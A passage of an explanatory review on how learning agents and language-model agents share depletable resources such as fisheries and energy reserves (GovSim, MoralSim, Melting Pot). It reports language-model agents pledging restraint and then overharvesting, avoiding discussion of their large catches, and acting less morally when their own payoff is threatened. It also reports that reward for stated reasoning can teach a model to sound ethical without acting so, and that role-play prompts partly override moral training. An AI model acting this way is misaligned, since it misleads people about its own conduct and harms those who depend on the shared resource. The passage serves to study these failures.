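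Sanctions can target the agents responsible. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) combined sanctions with reputation in a ten-agent version of Harvest. An agent's reputation fell if others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view, or fire the time-out beam at an agent in good standing. Its reputation rose if it stood next to one of those last apples and left it uneaten. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation did not affect the shooter's reputation.

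Without reputation, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to strip the field. With reputation, it rose above 110, and the agents spent less time in time-out. The harvest was highest when agents shared their opinions with the whole group, but equality was then lower than without reputation. Wu and Silva suggest that agents with a bad reputation became targets for the whole group and had trouble recovering. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents avoided most of this loss.

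These results don't show that reputation can control a truly selfish newcomer, because every agent's reward included its own reputation. A perfect reputation added as much reward at each step as eating an apple. For an agent that cared only about apples, the beam would be the only deterrent. The agents also reported their opinions honestly, whereas a selfish one might spread false accusations.

The rules can also penalize agents that did nothing wrong. An agent that sees no apples nearby lowers its opinion of every agent in view, including any that held back. The rules don't account for need either, so a starving agent that eats one of the last apples loses as much standing as a well-fed one.

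Agents with the same values may also divide the burden unevenly. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents to give weight to others' results, which each agent estimated as the reward it would have received in the other's place. The agents learned to cooperate in three social dilemmas, but the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing. In one game, some agents had to pull a lever, at a loss to themselves, so that others could leave. Keeping a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes made the agents share that job.

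### Retaliation and the duty not to harm

Whether an agent violates a duty not to harm when it retaliates depends on the baseline against which harm is measured. In the fishing game, a defector lands 4 if its neighbour keeps cooperating and 2 if the neighbour retaliates. Retaliation therefore does 2 units of harm compared with the neighbour's continued restraint, but no harm compared with what the defector would get when neither boat holds back.

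The second baseline seems easier to defend, because a boat that shows no restraint toward others doesn't seem entitled to restraint from them. Tennant and colleagues' deontological norm is similar in that it forbids defecting only against a partner that has just cooperated.

Withdrawing a favour is different from attacking. Suppose three agents share 10 units of food, and one has been living on 2 to leave more for the others. If an equal share is the standard, that agent can go back to taking 3.33 without harming anyone. If the agent takes 5 to punish a greedy neighbour, it may also leave the third agent short. A time-out beam affects only its target, but it can keep that agent from food it needs to survive.

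A designer could therefore allow sanctions only against an agent that has broken a norm, limit them to resources it doesn't need, and end them when its behaviour improves. However, an agent with nothing to spare could then break norms without punishment. That may be acceptable if it takes only what it needs, but the others would have to know how much it needs, and it would have a reason to exaggerate.

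### Changing everyone's incentives

Designers can avoid much of this by making exploitation unprofitable. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes methods that let agents reward one another, trade rewards, or sign contracts with payments. In the fishing game, a contract could require a boat that defects against a cooperator to pay it 1.5. Both boats would then end up with 2.5, which is less than the 3 the defector would get by cooperating and more than the 2 the cooperator would get by defecting. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

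The contract works only if it binds every boat. Similarly, a moral weight that makes moral behaviour dominant works only if every agent has it. If only one agent receives the moral reward, it will hold back no matter what the others do, so they can easily exploit it.

### Tests with unfamiliar agents

Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent test environments, places trained agents among others they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes a harvest game in which the trained agents can be placed with agents that harvest sustainably but fire at others, or with peaceful agents that take too much. These scenarios are useful for testing whether agents still show restraint outside the group they trained with.

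But high scores can be misleading. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues analysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams and 51 unfamiliar scenarios in *Beyond the high score* (2025). The top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation wasn't needed, and the organisers reported that the winner had used hand-written rules for particular environments.

The contest score also counts only the average return of the agents under test, so a group can score well by stripping a field while the unfamiliar agents hold back. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a score of 1.63 in a seven-agent harvest game, on a scale where 1 matches the best of the standard methods. This score doesn't measure whether the other agents had enough to eat, so an evaluator would also have to measure unmet need and harm among them.

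## Language-model agents that share a resource

Agents in most of the earlier experiments began with no habits and learned what to do from their rewards. A language model has already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, and usually also to be helpful and avoid harm, before it shares a resource with other agents. It can recognise overfishing from a written description and propose a catch limit to the other agents in ordinary words, but it can also agree to that limit and then take more.

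The moral notions that models start with are not very stable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites several findings that models' verdicts on moral dilemmas vary between samples and with superficial changes in wording.

### Five models and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a common-pool dilemma played in text. In its fishery scenario, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

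1. Every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
2. The agents learn what each of them caught, and discuss it freely.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses for good.

When the lake holds its full 100 tons of fish, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave double to 100. If each takes 12 tons, the lake recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the third month's catch empties it.

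The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds graze sheep on a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a shared river. Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times per model and counted how many months the resource lasted, up to 12. The table covers the 13 models in their main results.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months (of 15) | Average months survived | Average harvest per agent |
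|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0 | 1.0–1.8 | 20.0–24.0 |

A harvest of 20 per agent means the group took everything in the first month. Agents that harvested at the sustainable limit all year would have had 120 each. Several of the groups that failed in the first month divided their harvest very equally. Claude-3 Haiku's groups, for example, scored 91 out of 100 for equality.

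GPT-4o's groups were also vulnerable to a selfish agent. When such an agent joined four established agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In one run, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### What a change of prompt achieved

Piatti and colleagues then told each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The idea comes from universalization, a form of moral reasoning in which a person judges an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. With this addition, the resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent harvested 29 more units.

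This is a large effect for one sentence, but it may not be a moral one, because the sentence also tells the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have to work out. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight, and the models that were better at calculating the limit sustained the resource for longer. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the sentence out of its own version of GovSim because it would give the agents the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce. Giving agents the same number without mentioning everyone else would help to show how much of the effect comes from the number alone. The distinction matters less to someone running a real energy store, who could publish the limit every hour.

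Conversation seems to help too. Among the four models that did best, overuse was 22% higher when the agents could not talk. This measure is doubtful, however, because the printed formula counts an agent's harvest as overuse only if that harvest alone exceeds the limit for the whole group. Five agents could empty the lake by taking 20 tons each and still score zero for overuse.

### Newer models and an energy reserve

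These models date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since moved on to others. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, runs GovSim with GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B. The experiment closest to a real resource is a successor to GovSim in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), where four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) share an energy reserve.

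Each agent has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so the four together are 11 kWh short in every round. They can store their spare energy, contribute it to the reserve, switch off some of their demand, or draw on the reserve. The utility grid covers any remaining shortfall. The reserve starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest.

Each agent's instructions were to keep its own electricity service going. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

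All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow by at least 11 kWh per round, but overdrew it when it could regrow by only 10 or 9.17 kWh. In the scarcest condition, the reserve was on average 39% to 58% below the level at which it regrows fastest, depending on the model. Yet the agents could have closed the gap between need and regrowth if each had used about 0.46 kWh less, which is under 5% of a night's need.

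Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the reserve, so preserving it didn't require altruism. With a factor of 0.90, such agents would deplete it about as badly as the models did. The models thus behaved like selfish agents that gave too little weight to later rounds.

Part of this impatience may have been reasonable. The agents were not told how long the run would last, and an agent that expects a 10% chance of the run ending after each round should use a discount factor of 0.90 per round. Two of the three models are also small, inexpensive versions, so the strongest current models might do better. More reasoning does not guarantee this, however. In an experiment called SanctSim, reasoning models were more likely to live off others' contributions and avoided paying to punish those who did the same, according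 to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026).

### Payoffs against moral norms

GovSim's instructions avoid encouraging either cooperation or greed. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when the prompt makes the moral choice plain and that choice lowers their payoff. Their framework, MoralSim, places two games, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in three business settings. In the public goods game, players pay into a pot that the experimenters multiply and divide equally.

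In one setting, two companies compete for users, and each can train its model on data that violates users' privacy. With 100 new users a month, each company gets 50 if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. In the other settings, partners who have agreed by contract to report their earnings truthfully can break that contract, and manufacturers can choose a cheaper but more polluting process.

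The researchers tested nine models against opponents that always cooperated or always defected, and compared the moral settings with a neutral version of the same games. In some runs, the game ended early if the agent's payoff fell below a survival threshold. The table shows five of the models. For the runs with a survival threshold, "Threshold met" is the share of rounds in which the agent's payoff reached it.

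| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral setting | Threshold met, neutral | Threshold met, moral setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 86% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 100% | 54% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 100% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen-3-235B-A22B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |

The moral setting made every model more cooperative, so the models respond to moral content in a prompt. But none was consistently moral, and the most cooperative models often failed to meet their own needs. GPT-4o always earned enough to survive in the neutral games but did so only about half the time in the moral ones. All nine models cooperated less when survival was at stake.

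Most models cooperated most in the contract setting, where cheating harms the agent's own partner, and least in the privacy setting, where it harms users who take no part in the game. This is worrying for shared resources, since the people left without enough may have no agent acting for them.

The main experiment is harsher than many real situations because the opponents never react. Cooperation can't lead them to cooperate in return, so always defecting yields the highest payoff. Rewording the prompts changed GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's cooperation by only about 2 percentage points on average. This is reassuring given the unstable verdicts found elsewhere, although Backmann and colleagues tested this in only two configurations.

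### Stated and actual restraint

An agent's words are poor evidence of how much it will take. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues found that the four better models agreed in most conversations to limits at or below the sustainable one, yet the resource still collapsed in 36 of their 60 runs.

Broken promises may not explain this, because the agents harvest before they talk, and a group that empties the lake in the first month hasn't promised anything yet. But Piatti and colleagues noticed that an agent with an unusually large catch tended to avoid discussing it instead of negotiating for a bigger share.

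The gap is clearer in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which lets five agents govern a GovSim fishery themselves. The agents discuss possible rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. The rules can fine large catches, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the harder versions, the lake can barely support all five agents, or cannot support them all by fishing alone.

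The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Some of these laws would have saved the group by expelling a member, so rejecting them is morally defensible and doesn't show a lack of restraint, but rejecting a limit on catches is harder to excuse. The agents also sacrificed one another and themselves while expressing ethical concern throughout. Longer reasoning and starting with a stocked treasury both helped somewhat.

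An evaluator can measure the gap between pledges and actions by subtracting what each agent pledged to take from what it took. If five agents pledge to catch 10 tons each and one catches 15, that agent exceeds its pledge by 5 tons, and the lake recovers to 90 tons instead of 100. This works in GovSim because every catch becomes public. A meter could provide the same information about energy use.

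### Training with moral rewards

The experiments so far changed the prompt or the rules but not the models. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model reads a description of the game and picks one of two labelled actions, and the training makes highly rewarded choices more likely.

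The team reused the selfish, utilitarian and deontological rewards from its earlier work with simple learners. One version adds the deontological penalty to the agent's own payoff, a mixture the earlier study had left for future work. The model learned to cooperate when trained with the moral rewards.

In another experiment, the model trained on its own payoffs until it played selfishly, then switched to a moral reward. It partly unlearned the selfish strategy, which is encouraging for anyone who has to correct an agent already in use, but some of the old behaviour remained.

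Tennant and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models in four other two-player games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but it is less clear that the models learned moral principles. The utilitarian model cooperated regardless of the situation, whereas a true utilitarian would defect in a game where both players gain most by defecting. Swapping the two action labels also changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that it had partly learned to favour one of the labels. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that what the models learned generalises.

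Moral training can also affect a model's other judgments. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Arth Singh (2026) applied similar rewards to three larger models. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, became much better on average at resisting prompts designed to override its moral behaviour, although telling it to play a named fictional character still partly worked. But its accuracy on 200 questions from an ethics benchmark fell from 78.0% to 66.5%, while the two smaller models scored about the same as before or slightly better. Singh rewarded some of the models for the moral quality of their stated reasoning, as graded by another language model, and warns that such a reward can teach a model to sound ethical without choosing differently.

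A designer can also train an agent without trial and error. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the choices that a given set of preferences implies and trains GPT-4o to imitate them. One set is purely selfish. The other belongs to *homo moralis*, an agent that gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Training on this second set incorporates the principle behind GovSim's added sentence.

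### Training agents to cooperate on conditions

Reinforcement learning without a moral reward can undo models' initial tendency to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models to maximise their own payoffs in three two-player games, and the models became greedy in all three. The greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, because it was too cooperative.

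In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, players divide coins. In each round, a private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines how much the coins are worth to each player. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. If the claims add up to more than the supply, each player gets a share in proportion to its claim.

Suppose two players divide 10 coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the better hand and 1 point to the other. If both claim everything, they get 5 coins each, for a total of 55 points. If the player with the worse hand claims none, the total is 100. When the players are equally likely to hold the better hand, each averages 50 points per round if whoever has the worse hand gives way, compared with 27.5 if both always claim everything. But this works only if they are honest about their hands, and a player can gain immediately by exaggerating.

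Piche and colleagues trained agents for these games with Advantage Alignment, a method that changes how strongly training reinforces each action. In simplified form, without discounting, the weight on an action is

A₁ + β × A₂ × (sum of A₁ over earlier steps)

A₁ is how much better the action turned out for the agent than usual, A₂ is the same for its partner, and β sets the strength of the second term. Suppose β is 1, and giving way leaves the agent 0.5 worse off than usual and its partner 1 better off. If the agent has been doing well, with an earlier sum of 2, the weight is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and training reinforces giving way. If the earlier sum is −2, the weight is −2.5, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help a partner when their earlier interactions have gone well for it, and to stop when they have gone badly.

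The trained agents achieved higher joint payoffs than greedy ones, and a greedy agent that went on learning against them could not exploit them, which addresses the main weakness of Tennant and colleagues' unconditional cooperators. But this approach protects only partners that can reciprocate, so it offers nothing to a neighbour in need who has nothing to give. Trust-and-Split also reveals both hands after every round, so a player soon finds out whether the other lied, whereas households' real needs are harder to discover.

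### From text games to a real resource

On a hopeful reading, the failures look fixable. Many of GovSim's groups collapsed because the agents did not foresee the consequences of their harvests, and telling them the limit in one sentence kept the resource alive for months longer. The energy agents needed only a little more patience. Training can make even a small model play less selfishly, and can produce agents that cooperate without being easily exploited. Language models, unlike tables of learned values, can also explain a proposed limit to the people it affects.

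A sceptic would reply that none of these experiments trained agents to share a resource that can run out. Those with such a resource relied on prompts and rules, while the training experiments used two players and a resource that could not be depleted. In the energy reserve, all four agents had the same need, so none had to decide, for example, whether a clinic should get more than an office. The games are also short. The energy runs lasted 24 rounds, whereas an agent that manages a building hour by hour makes 8,760 decisions a year. MoralSim's models also acted less morally when their survival was at risk, which is when a neighbour most needs protection.

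The sceptical reading has more support at present, because text games are better at exposing failure than at establishing safety. A model that drains a reserve even when the prompt explains the danger is a poor choice to run a real one. Preserving the reserve is weaker evidence, because the task would be harder in a neighbourhood where needs differ and some agents lie about theirs. Language models could still be useful there as negotiators, provided that a separate program, such as a shield, enforces the limit on what each agent can draw.
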